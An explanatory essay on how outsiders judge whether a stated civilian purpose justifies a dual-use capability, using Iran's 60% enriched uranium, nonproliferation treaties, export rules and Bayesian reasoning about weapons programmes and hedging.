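# Judging whether a stated civilian purpose justifies a dual-use capability

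## What is being judged: purposes, capabilities and risk

A dual-use capability is equipment, material, knowledge or software that can serve both peaceful and harmful or military ends. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and a laboratory that studies a virus to design a vaccine may learn things that would help someone spread it. Governments, laboratories and companies usually defend such a capability by stating a peaceful purpose for it. Outsiders then have to judge whether the stated purpose justifies the capability, generally without knowing what the owner privately intends. They have the most experience making this judgment about nuclear technology.

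Iran's uranium programme is a current example. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most readily. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. On 9 June 2026, France's ambassador to the United Nations, speaking for a group of European and Gulf governments, the United States and the European Union, said there was "no credible civilian justification" for holding that much uranium at that level (United Nations, *Jérôme Bonnafont (France) on Non-proliferation*, transcript, 2026). Iran's mission to the UN called the accusations baseless and said that Iran "has never sought nuclear weapons" (The National, *Gulf and European states raise big concern over Iran's nuclear programme*, 2026).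 The mission had argued in May that the law sets no limit on enrichment levels while inspectors supervise the work (Gokmen, *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026).

Iran and the United States missed the 17 August deadline they had set for a final agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). They were no closer to an agreement in December.

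### Three questions in one phrase

A diplomat who says that Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium has no civilian justification may mean that Iran is lying about why it has the uranium (a question of sincerity), that no civilian facility in Iran needs uranium of that kind in that quantity (fit), or that even a real civilian use that matched the stock perfectly would not be worth the danger to everyone else (worth). People often confuse these questions. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), delivered in September, denied that there was any civilian justification for accumulating so much highly enriched uranium, and a few lines later expressed "serious doubts" that the programme was exclusively peaceful. The denial mainly concerns fit and the doubts mainly concern sincerity, and they need different evidence to support them.

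Outsiders judge whether a stated purpose is sincere by looking for signs of what the owner intends. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026), the agency has said that it had no credible indication of a coordinated nuclear weapons programme in Iran. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped it resolve older questions about undeclared material and sites. These positions are compatible because inspectors can lack both evidence of a bomb programme and the access they would need to rule one out.

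Sincerity is harder to judge when the owner has given several reasons. In a single announcement in April 2021, Iran's envoy in Vienna said that enrichment to 60% would improve the quality and quantity of the country's medical isotopes and presented the move as a response to an apparent act of sabotage at the Natanz enrichment site, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran begins enriching uranium to 60%*. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi gave a broader reason in February 2026, saying that Iran's insistence on enrichment was "not merely technical or economic" and came from a desire for independence and dignity, according to Reuters' *Iran Insists on Right to Enrichment, Ready for Confidence-Building* (2026). Medicine, retaliation and national standing could all be real motives at once, and although none of them is a plan to build a bomb, only medicine is a civilian use in the ordinary sense.

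Fit is a comparison between what the owner has and what the stated purpose needs. An outsider can make it without knowing the owner's motives, but can't infer those motives from the result. Honest governments overbuild because they forecast badly or want prestige, and a patient, dishonest government can build only what a civilian program needs.

The question of worth remains even after an outsider has granted the other two, because the danger from a capability does not depend only on what its present owner wants. A later government may want something else, or someone may steal the material. In March 2026, The National reported, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said he could not exclude that continued war would persuade some factions in Iran's government that the country needed a nuclear weapon. If that happened, a stock that earlier officials had accumulated with no thought of weapons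 would be just as useful to successors who wanted one.

### Three tests

Outsiders can use three tests. The first is the consistency test, in which they check whether the kind, amount and timing of the capability match what the stated purpose needs. For Iran's 60% uranium, they would start with which facilities could use it. The Bushehr power plant uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*, and the Tehran research reactor runs on 20% fuel, according to the IAEA. An observer would therefore look for another facility, existing or planned, that uses 60% material, then work out how many kilograms a year it would consume and when it would start. Given the 2021 announcement, medical isotope production is the obvious candidate. The IAEA noted in June 2026 that the Iranian facility that extracts such isotopes from irradiated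 material was not processing any uranium at the time, but the timing part of the test has to allow for the possibility that a stock is meant for future needs.

The necessity test is whether something less dangerous could serve the stated purpose about as well. Medical isotope production can use uranium enriched to no more than 20%, according to *A guide to uranium enrichment*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Bushehr runs on imported fuel, which shows that a country can operate a power reactor without enriching uranium itself. Most of the argument is then about what counts as "about as well". Foreign suppliers can cut a customer off, and a government that fears this will rate imported fuel below its own. Araghchi's appeal to independence goes further, since imported fuel cannot serve the purpose at all if the purpose is to depend on nobody. An owner can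 nearly always pass the necessity test by describing the purpose broadly enough. The outsider therefore has to settle what the purpose is before looking for substitutes, and be suspicious if it widens each time one is found.

In the cost-benefit test, the outsider asks whether the benefit of the stated purpose exceeds its cost. To find out whether a purely civilian planner would have bought the capability, an analyst counts only the costs that such a planner would pay. The answer is evidence about sincerity, because people seldom spend heavily on something that loses money unless they want it for another reason. To decide whether the capability is justified, which is the question of worth, the analyst must also count the risk to others. The necessity test also belongs mainly to the question of worth, because there is no good reason to run a risk that brings no benefit.

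A little notation shows how the necessity test and the second version of the cost-benefit test fit together. Let B be the benefit of the capability, C its ordinary cost and R the expected harm to others, meaning the probability of misuse or accident multiplied by the damage. The capability passes the cost-benefit test if B − C is greater than R. Now let B′, C′ and R′ be the same quantities for the best substitute. The capability beats the substitute only if

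(B − C) − (B′ − C′) > R − R′

or in words, only if the extra benefit it brings is larger than the extra danger.

A hypothetical facility produces medical isotopes worth $50 million a year after costs. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody diverts its material and does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, twice the benefit, so the civilian purpose doesn't justify the capability, even if the owners are sincere and every kilogram on the site goes into isotopes.

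If the chance of diversion is instead 1 in 10,000, expected harm falls to $10 million and the facility passes, with a net benefit of $40 million. But if a safer process would yield $45 million of isotopes with a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same disaster, its expected harm is $1 million and its net benefit is $44 million, so it is still the better choice. A tenfold change in one probability reversed the first verdict on the facility, and nobody knows the probability of a rare catastrophe to within a factor of ten.

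Conversely, a capability can pass the tests even when the government seeking it is insincere. Suppose a government privately hopes to have a bomb one day and begins by buying an ordinary power reactor. Its cities are short of electricity, and the reactor is the cheapest way to supply them. The seller provides the fuel and takes it back after use, and no alternative would be noticeably safer. The reactor therefore passes all three tests. The tests are still working as intended, because they assess the capability, and this one adds little to anyone's danger beyond some trained engineers. If the government later adds an enrichment plant, outsiders can apply the same tests to it.

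### Why one plant serves reactors and bombs

According to ECFR's guide, operators enrich uranium by converting the ore into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spinning it at high speed in centrifuges to concentrate the slightly lighter uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so operators link many into cascades, with each stage passing its output to the next. Nothing in the process is specific to reactor fuel. To reach a higher enrichment level, operators feed the product in again. Iran first reached 60% this way in 2021, when, according to World Nuclear News, it fed uranium already enriched to 5% into two cascades at Natanz.

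Most of the work of making bomb material is already done by the time uranium is enriched enough for an ordinary power station. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are heavier atoms that the operator wants to remove. Reaching 4%, the level of power-reactor fuel, means removing about 825 of those 993. Reaching 60% means removing about 163 more, and going from 60% to 90% means removing only about another four. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and effort does not track the atom count exactly, but the overall pattern is the same. ECFR points out that 90% is not a hard threshold, since a weapon can use a lower concentration if it contains more material.

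Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units, or SWU. The number of SWU needed depends on the amount of product, how enriched the starting material and the product are, and how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. Engineers also rate centrifuges by the SWU each can deliver in a year, so outsiders can compare a plant's capacity with what a reactor or a bomb requires.

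They can also estimate breakout time, which is how long an owner would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb from existing stocks and plant. In a hypothetical case where the enrichment requires 1,000 more SWU and the plant delivers 10,000 a year, breakout takes about five weeks, plus any time needed to rearrange the cascades. A more enriched stock shortens breakout time because less work remains, and more or better centrifuges also shorten it. Iran had both by May 2025, according to ECFR. The estimate doesn't include the time a state would need to build a warhead and a means of delivering it.

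Any such estimate also assumes that outsiders know what stocks and facilities exist, and in Iran they no longer do. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but Iran had declared a fourth at Isfahan the day before the attacks began, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material. Governments disagree about why the agency lacks this information. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that in November 2026 four Western governments accused Iran of withholding information and access that it owes the agency, while Iran, Russia and China answered that full inspections could resume only once attacks and threats against Iran had ended.

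Reprocessing is the other route to a bomb. While a reactor runs, some of the heavier uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Reprocessing dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can go into new reactor fuel or a weapon. This doesn't require centrifuges, because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But the fuel is so radioactive that technicians must work by remote control behind heavy shielding, in rooms called hot cells. Hot cells are also dual-use. Iran uses a set of them to separate medical isotopes, and the IAEA wants to monitor those cells for signs of reprocessing.

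### Latent capability and hedging

A state that can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on a useful scale, and has competent engineers, may be able to build a nuclear weapon quickly if it decides to. This ability is called a latent capability, and it can be a by-product of a large civilian industry whose managers have never thought about weapons. Hedging is the policy of deliberately keeping a latent capability while leaving open the decision to build a weapon. A hedging state's centrifuges may look identical to those of a state that is not hedging.

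Hedging makes sincerity hard to judge, because a hedging government can truthfully deny having a weapons programme and may also want the electricity or the isotopes. Finding no coordinated weapons programme, as the IAEA did in Iran, therefore does not rule out hedging. A poor fit with civilian needs does not prove hedging either, since a government might well accumulate material it has no civilian use for in order to have something to trade away. According to ECFR, Iranian leaders say they accelerated their nuclear work after 2018 in response to sanctions and to the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement that had limited it.

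### Pathogens and AI models

Export regulators and biologists define dual use somewhat differently. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, contrasts official definitions based on the item itself, such as the European Commission's, with others based on who uses a technology and how. One proposal for overseeing pathogen research also covered accidents, so work could qualify as dual-use even if nobody intended harm. This approach is more useful for judging whether a civilian purpose justifies a capability, because a laboratory leak can kill people even when the laboratory's stated purpose is sincere.

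The same three questions apply to biology and computing, where there is much less physical evidence to examine. Enriching uranium at scale takes rows of centrifuges and a supply of material that inspectors can weigh. A laboratory can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample, using the incubators and freezers it would need for vaccine work, so the amount it holds is weak evidence of its purpose. Harris adds that biological and information technology are already available around the world, and that companies and private individuals could misuse them, as well as states.

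A general-purpose AI model, which can perform many kinds of task on request, gives inspectors still less to examine. The data centre that trains it is large and visible, but the finished model is a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy. A model good at finding flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. No measurement of the file is equivalent to uranium's enrichment level, and the two uses may differ only in who is using the model and what they do with its answer.

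## What treaties and export rules require of a peaceful purpose

Three treaties deal with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and a stated peaceful purpose has a different legal role in each. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires the least explanation. In Article II, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". In Article III, those members accept safeguards on their nuclear material, and all members agree not to export such material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes in conformity with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025) points out that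 the article does not specify whether this right covers enrichment or reprocessing. The treaty also sets no maximum level or quantity.

### Types and quantities

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) similarly counts a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack.

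Both conventions therefore make the consistency test part of the ban. A defence laboratory may hold ten grams of nerve agent to test gas masks. If it holds ten tonnes, its government has broken the convention even if nobody proves a plan to use them, because mask testing does not need that much. (The chemical convention also limits each member to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals it lists.) A waterworks can store far more chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, because disinfecting a city's water takes that much.

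Under the chemical convention, a stated peaceful purpose must be sincere, and the chemicals must suit it. Chlorine in an amount suitable for a waterworks is still a chemical weapon if its owner intends to release it over a town. Neither the chemical nor the biological convention requires a member to show that the benefit of its work outweighs the danger, or that no safer method exists. A laboratory that makes an influenza virus more transmissible in order to design vaccines can therefore comply fully with the biological convention. Whether the experiment is allowed depends on national rules on pathogen research.

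Under the NPT, the lack of a civilian use for nuclear material is at most evidence of a breach. If the treaty used the biological convention's words, Iran would have to point to a civilian use for its 60% uranium, and France, by denying that there is a credible one, would be accusing Iran of breaking the treaty.

The difference is partly physical. The bacterium that causes anthrax is the same organism in a vaccine laboratory and in a bomb, and negotiators couldn't list every dangerous agent in advance, including those nobody had yet discovered. They needed purpose to separate what they wanted to ban from what they wanted to allow. A nuclear explosive is a recognisable device, so they could ban it outright. Article II even covers a device its owner wants only for digging canals, an idea engineers took seriously in the 1960s. A peaceful purpose is therefore no defence for having the device,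 although an owner of the material that goes into it doesn't have to prove that the purpose is peaceful.

Highly enriched uranium also has civilian uses. *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012) lists medical isotope production, fast reactors and research reactors, some of which use uranium enriched to as much as 93%. A low limit on enrichment for every country would have ruled out these uses. The treaty was also a bargain in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons while five kept them. Those that gave them up wanted access to civilian technology in return, and would hardly have agreed to justify each purchase to the five.

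### Who has to prove what

Under the NPT, the owner of an enrichment plant must let inspectors account for the enriched uranium but does not have to explain why it wants the material. The standard safeguards agreement allows the IAEA's board to report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, even if inspectors have not found a diversion.

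The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out inspections under the chemical convention, and members must declare their relevant chemicals and plants to it. The biological convention sets a demanding test but has no inspectors to apply it. A government that suspects another of breaking the biological convention can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block an investigation. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium very precisely, but they have no treaty standard for how much uranium is excessive.

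This leaves hedging lawful. Viski notes that a state could legally import enrichment technology, use it to prepare for a bomb and then withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice, though she considers the likelihood of this debatable. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only country to have left.

### The economic clause in the 2006 offer

Diplomats have tried several times to supply the test of peaceful purpose that the nuclear treaty lacks. In June 2006 China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States offered Iran reactors, fuel and trade if it suspended enrichment during negotiations. The Acronym Institute's *Elements of a Revised Proposal to Iran* (2006) reproduces a draft of the offer that was leaked to ABC News. One of the draft's three conditions for a later review of the suspension was that Iran show that any new nuclear activity had a "credible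 and coherent economic rationale" in support of its existing civilian power programme.

The Arms Control Association attributes this phrase to American officials, who it says were moving away from an earlier demand that Iran never enrich at all. But the six governments left it out of the official text. It is missing from both the version the French ambassador sent to the Security Council (de La Sablière (2006), in *Letter dated 13 July 2006 from the Permanent Representative of France*) and the copy, dated 6 June, in the British Foreign Affairs Committee's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*. In both, the review depends on the IAEA confirming that Iran has resolved all outstanding concerns, and on confirmation that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activities and has regained international confidence. The official offer therefore made enrichment depend on whether other governments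 believed Iran, and dropped the condition that Iran have an economic use for the fuel.

Iran would have struggled to meet the economic condition. It had no power reactor in operation in 2006, and the clause referred to the *existing* programme, which would seem to exclude planned reactors. The same draft promised Iran a share in a Russian enrichment centre and a reserve of up to five years' fuel. With those supplies available, Iran would have had little economic reason to build its own enrichment plant.

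According to Kerr's *U.S., Allies Await Iran's Response to Nuclear Offer*, Iran wanted its own plant to protect against interruptions in foreign supply. It had some reason to worry. The Arms Control Association recounts that the Shah's government put $1 billion into Eurodif, a European enrichment consortium, in the 1970s, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from it. An economist could price security of supply as a benefit. National independence is harder to price, and the word "economic" would probably have excluded it.

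The draft also would have let Iran's opponents decide whether the country had met its obligations. The IAEA, its board and the Security Council would all have had to agree, which Kerr observed amounted to an American veto over any future centrifuge plant. The fairness of a test of purpose depends on who applies it, and a buyer that expects to fail regardless of its evidence has little reason to present any.

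Iran rejected the offer in August 2006 because it required a suspension of enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*. Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador to the IAEA, then wrote that the six governments had wanted Iran to suspend activities "not necessary for a civil nuclear program", and that the Security Council had since made suspension mandatory (Schulte (2006), in *Webblog by Gregory Schulte on the P5+1 Incentive Package Offered to Iran*).

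### What suppliers may ask of a buyer

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal body of exporting countries, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its members adopt guidelines by consensus and put them into their own national law. For decades the guidelines called for suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. As a condition of sale, the buyer of an enrichment plant also had to agree not to enrich above 20% without the supplier's consent, a limit the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not impose.

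In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the group refuse to sell this technology to any country that did not already have full-scale working plants. Most members objected. France suggested a list of criteria instead, and one criterion in a Canadian draft was an acceptable reason for the import. By 2008 the group had a text with two kinds of criteria. The "objective" criteria, such as belonging to the NPT and complying with it, were mandatory. Under the "subjective" criteria, which the Arms Control Association's *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports* quotes, suppliers would consider whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting the technology to support civil nuclear power, whether the sale would harm the buyer's stability and security, and how stable conditions were in general.

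Turkey objected most persistently, fearing that suppliers would turn it down because of its neighbours, whatever its own record. South Korea, which planned to become a major nuclear exporter, wanted to keep the chance of acquiring the technology later. Canada, the Netherlands and South Africa argued that a country that met every objective criterion had already shown its commitment and should not face a further judgment about its reasons, according to Viski.

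In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group replaced its list of subjective criteria with an instruction that suppliers take into account "at their national discretion, any relevant factors as may be applicable". In *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, Hibbs (2011) concluded that the change would make no substantive difference, since an exporter could still refuse a buyer whose reasons it doubted. Under a later version of the group's guidelines, suppliers should not authorise a sale unless the buyer meets "at least" all the listed criteria, so they can still refuse a buyer that meets them all.

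Hibbs is right about the power to refuse, but the buyer lost the benefits of a published criterion, which tells it what it has to show and lets outsiders compare how suppliers treat similar cases. A supplier using its discretion can turn down one country and accept another without giving a reason. Turkey removed the test because it feared suppliers would apply it unfairly, but unfairness would be harder to prove without it.

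Viski found no country that had openly imported an enrichment or reprocessing capability from a supplier since the group was formed. Countries that wanted one used smuggling networks, false papers and dual-use goods. Export criteria can slow such a programme, but they can't settle whether an existing plant is justified.

### Practical needs

The agreements of 2013 and 2015 came closer to a workable test for an existing plant. In the interim Joint Plan of Action of November 2013, Iran and the six governments said a final settlement would include an enrichment programme with agreed parameters "consistent with practical needs". The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015 repeated those words in its preamble and turned them into fixed-term numerical limits on enrichment level, stockpile and centrifuges.

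Neither document defines "practical need". On a strict reading, Iran had almost no need to enrich uranium, since Russia was supplying the fuel for its only power reactor. But both agreements assumed that Iran would keep enriching, so the negotiators cannot have meant that a need exists only where nobody else can supply the fuel. The phrase let them agree on numerical limits without first agreeing on whether Iran should have an enrichment plant. They also stated in 2015 that the deal set no precedent for other countries or for interpreting the NPT.

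In June 2025 the Arms Control Association proposed a more explicit version. Iran would keep enrichment below 5%. The parties could later raise the limit to 20% if Iran demonstrated a practical need, for instance because it could no longer buy fuel for its Tehran research reactor. Enrichment capacity could grow as new reactors reached construction milestones that the IAEA had verified. Iran would have to produce the evidence, and much of it would be physical. It would gain little from exaggerating its plans, because capacity would rise only with construction, which takes years and a great deal of money.

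### The argument in 2026

Iran argues that the legal test is whether nuclear material has been diverted, and that it has passed. Its envoy told the 2026 NPT review conference that the IAEA had accounted for Iran's enriched uranium down to the last gram and had never reported any of it being diverted, according to the Iranian state media outlet Al-Alam (*مندوب ايران لدى الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*). In October, another Iranian envoy told the UN General Assembly that Article IV covers the full fuel cycle and that no state can rewrite the treaty alone (Mehr News, *No single nation can unilaterally rewrite NPT*).

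In December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported Iran's right to enrich uranium but said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows enrichment to about 3% (72news.ru, *Генсек ООН выступил за право Ирана на мирное обогащение урана*, 2026). A few days later, in Doha, he put the figure at 3.75% (24ur, *Guterres nakazal pot do dogovora*). Iran's mission in Vienna replied that neither the NPT nor any other binding international instrument sets a 3% ceiling (Press TV, *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment*, 2026). The mission is right about the NPT. Guterres may have been thinking of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which set a limit of 3.67%.

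The United States has the narrowest reading of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has long held that the article includes no right to enrich, and it has opposed any deal that does not end Iranian enrichment, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Tổng thư ký Liên hợp quốc đề xuất Mỹ chấp nhận quyền*. That reading is hard to support from the text, which makes no exception for particular technologies. Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands all have enrichment plants but no nuclear weapons of their own.

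Critics have a better argument in the words "for peaceful purposes" in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article protects only peaceful uses, so a state that can't name one for its uranium enriched to 60% can't claim that protection. This reading is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the state has broken the treaty. For that, critics need to show a violation of Article II, which bans making or acquiring a nuclear weapon, or of the safeguards that Article III requires.

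Iran and its critics can cite the same early interpretation of Article II. William Foster, who led the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enriching uranium or stockpiling it in connection with a peaceful programme would not violate the article as long as safeguards applied. Iran can point to the safeguards, while its critics can argue that a stock with no identifiable civilian user is not connected with a peaceful programme. Foster also said that facts showing an activity's purpose to be a nuclear explosive would tend to show non-compliance, so on his view a poor fit with civilian needs is evidence of a violation but not a violation in itself.

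The case against Iran is stronger on inspections. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran's first enrichment work broke its safeguards obligations and was part of a weapons effort before 2003. Whatever inspectors had accounted for by June 2025, they have not been able to verify the stock since the bombing. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, according to ETV Bharat's *Iran Denounces Austria For Blocking Its Nuclear Chief From A Meeting* (2026). Iran replies that it has not suspended its obligations and holds the attackers responsible for the lack of inspections. That may well excuse a delay, but inspectors still can't verify the stock.

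The NPT sets no binding limit on enrichment, but the Security Council may have imposed one on Iran. Its resolutions from 2006 onwards required Iran to suspend all enrichment, until the 2015 agreement superseded them. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in 2025. If that step was legally valid, which Iran, Russia and China deny, the demand for suspension is back in force and Iran may not enrich any uranium, however much its reactors need.

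### When the accuser has to show a military purpose

Trade law instead requires the state that restricts a sale to justify the restriction. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban exports to one another. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade makes exceptions for essential security interests. One exception covers trade in arms, and trade in other goods when it is carried on, directly or indirectly, "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".

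Some trade lawyers have proposed reading a "purpose test" into these words. Under this test, a government could put a product on its control list by showing that it has possible military applications. To block a particular shipment, the government would need evidence, at the time it acted, that the goods were probably going to supply a military, not just that a military could use them. Uranium falls under a separate exception for fissionable materials, which does not mention purpose.

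A dispute from 1949 shows how a government might meet such a test. Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, and the United States described an application to export ball bearings for farm machinery. Its experts had looked at the size, type and precision of the bearings and concluded that they were for aircraft or other military uses. The seller's government was checking whether the goods were consistent with the buyer's stated purpose. The other members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint.

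The proposed test has a serious weakness because Article XXI also lets governments withhold information they think would harm their security if disclosed. A government can claim to have evidence about a buyer and decline to produce it. WTO panels have held that they can review whether the conditions for an exception exist, but most of the security cases they have decided concerned a neighbouring clause about war and emergencies. If panels accept secrecy as a reason for weak evidence, governments may only have to show that a product has possible military uses, a standard that nearly every advanced computer chip would meet. In a December 2022 complaint against American chip controls, China argued that the controls covered civilian goods and commercial companies. American officials said that the chips served China's military modernisation and that the WTO could not review questions of national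 security.

In armed conflict, a mistake about an object's purpose can lead to its destruction. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, forces may attack an object if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. "Use" means what the object does now, and "purpose" means its intended future use. An object that meets both conditions for attack loses its civilian status even if it still has civilian uses, but attackers must still weigh the expected harm to civilians.

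The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) applies this to data centres. It argues that forces may sometimes lawfully attack servers that no military is using, and that a contract for military use can be enough evidence of an adversary's intentions. It goes further, suggesting that servers might qualify as targets because of their specific capabilities, and 3D printers because a workshop can switch them to making drone parts. This reasoning substitutes capability for intention, and most advanced equipment could be useful to an army. But under the same Article 52, attackers who doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action must presume that it is not.

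## Theory: what can be inferred from a stated purpose

A government that wants a bomb will nearly always say that its enrichment plant is for reactor fuel, because otherwise it would have to admit that it is breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that does want reactor fuel will say the same, so the statement should barely change outsiders' minds about the plant's purpose.

A stated purpose, like any other evidence, supports one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation. Armed guards are expected at a weapons plant, but operators of civilian plants hire them too, so an outsider learns almost nothing from seeing them. An analyst therefore needs to ask how well a finding fits the civilian explanation as well as the suspected one.

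### Weighing an observation

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, turns the comparison into arithmetic. Let W be the hypothesis that a programme is for weapons, C the hypothesis that it is civilian, and E a new observation. If P(W | E) stands for the probability of W given E, the rule in its odds form is

P(W | E) / P(C | E) = (P(W) / P(C)) × (P(E | W) / P(E | C))

The left side is the odds on a weapons programme after the observation. P(W) / P(C) is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the observation. P(E | W) / P(E | C) is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the observation is if the programme is for weapons than if it is civilian. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

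In an example with invented numbers, an outsider starts by giving a programme a 5% chance of being for weapons, which is odds of 1 to 19. An economist then finds that the country's enrichment plant costs more than buying fuel abroad. Suppose 90% of weapons programmes fail this economic test, but so do 60% of civilian ones, because governments subsidise them for prestige or security of supply. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 19. The probability rises only from 5% to about 7%, because the finding is also common among civilian programmes.

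If inspectors instead find something 20 times more likely in a weapons programme than in a civilian one, such as a hidden second plant, the odds that the programme is for weapons become 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%. The outsider's judgement is still little better than a coin toss, because the programme was so unlikely to be for weapons to begin with.

With these numbers, passing the economic test would be stronger evidence than failing it. Only 10% of weapons programmes pass, against 40% of civilian ones, so a pass divides the odds of a weapons programme by four and lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.3%. This holds only if nobody is trying to pass. A government that knows which tests outsiders use can spend money on meeting them, and a pass becomes less reassuring as more weapons programmes achieve it.

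If every civilian programme and 99% of weapons programmes state a peaceful purpose, hearing that statement lowers the probability that a programme is for weapons only from 5% to 4.95%. A detailed declaration is more useful because outsiders can check the details, such as which reactor the fuel is for, how much it needs and when it will start.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure. An outsider who began at 30% would reach 39% after the failed economic test and 90% after the hidden plant. Two governments that agree on every observation can therefore still disagree about the programme's purpose. Ideally they would base the starting figure on how often past programmes declared as civilian turned out to be for weapons.

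### Findings that share a cause

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of several findings together only if the findings are independent under each hypothesis, and often they aren't. Suppose a government builds an enrichment plant to supply ten reactors, then cancels eight of them in a recession. The plant loses money, has far more capacity than the remaining reactors need, and produces fuel that nobody has ordered. An analyst who starts from a probability of 5% and treats these as three independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.5, arrives at about 15%. Ten such findings would give 75%. But all three have the same cause. Once the analyst knows that the plant is losing money because the reactors were cancelled, the spare capacity and unsold fuel are what a civilian programme would be expected to show, and the probability should stay close to 7%.

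Analysts can avoid counting the same evidence twice by asking how probable each new finding is under each hypothesis, given everything already known. Five intelligence reports that all rest on one informant then count for little more than one report. The same is true of five economic studies that all rely on the same estimate of the price of imported fuel.

### Hedging as a third hypothesis

Neither of the two explanations considered so far fits a hedging government, which keeps open the option of building a bomb. Such governments may be common. Forecasters in the 1960s feared that dozens of states would build nuclear weapons, but Levite argues in *Never Say Never Again* that many states instead reversed course, held back or hedged. Levite (2019) also stresses the need to consider alternative explanations when a state's activity looks related to weapons.

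To see what hedging does to the arithmetic, suppose the outsider starts with a 75% probability that the programme is purely civilian, 20% that the government is hedging and 5% that it is building a bomb. (These numbers are invented too.) Inspectors find the hidden plant. Such plants turn up in 60% of weapons programmes, 40% of hedging ones and 3% of civilian ones, so the find is still twenty times likelier under weapons than under a civilian purpose. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching percentage and rescaling so that the results add up to 100% gives:

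| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Purely civilian | 75% | 17% |
| Hedging | 20% | 60% |
| Weapons | 5% | 23% |

The analyst with two hypotheses had put weapons at 51% and a civilian purpose at 49%. Both figures were far too high because they left out hedging, which explains the hidden plant nearly as well as a bomb programme does. A hidden plant is twenty times as likely under a weapons programme as under a civilian one, but only 1.5 times as likely as under hedging. To tell a weapons programme from hedging, outsiders need evidence about steps a hedger has less reason to take, such as building a warhead.

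### How easily outsiders can tell the uses apart

Likelihood ratios as high as twenty are possible only if a technology's civilian and military uses look different. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) calls this quality distinguishability. It grades weapons technologies on it to explain why states have managed to limit some weapons that have civilian counterparts and not others.

They judge distinguishability by four attributes. The first is physical characteristics, such as the heavy armour and large guns that a battleship has and a cargo ship lacks. The second is development pathways, meaning whether engineers use the same equipment and methods to make the civilian and military versions. The third is deployment patterns, meaning whether owners station and operate the two versions differently. The fourth is conversion speed, because outsiders have more time to notice when a civilian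 asset takes longer to turn into a weapon.

Nuclear technology does badly on all four, because the same plants can supply both reactors and bombs and the engineering overlaps until the final stage. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1963 that the earlier stages of the plutonium route to a bomb were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

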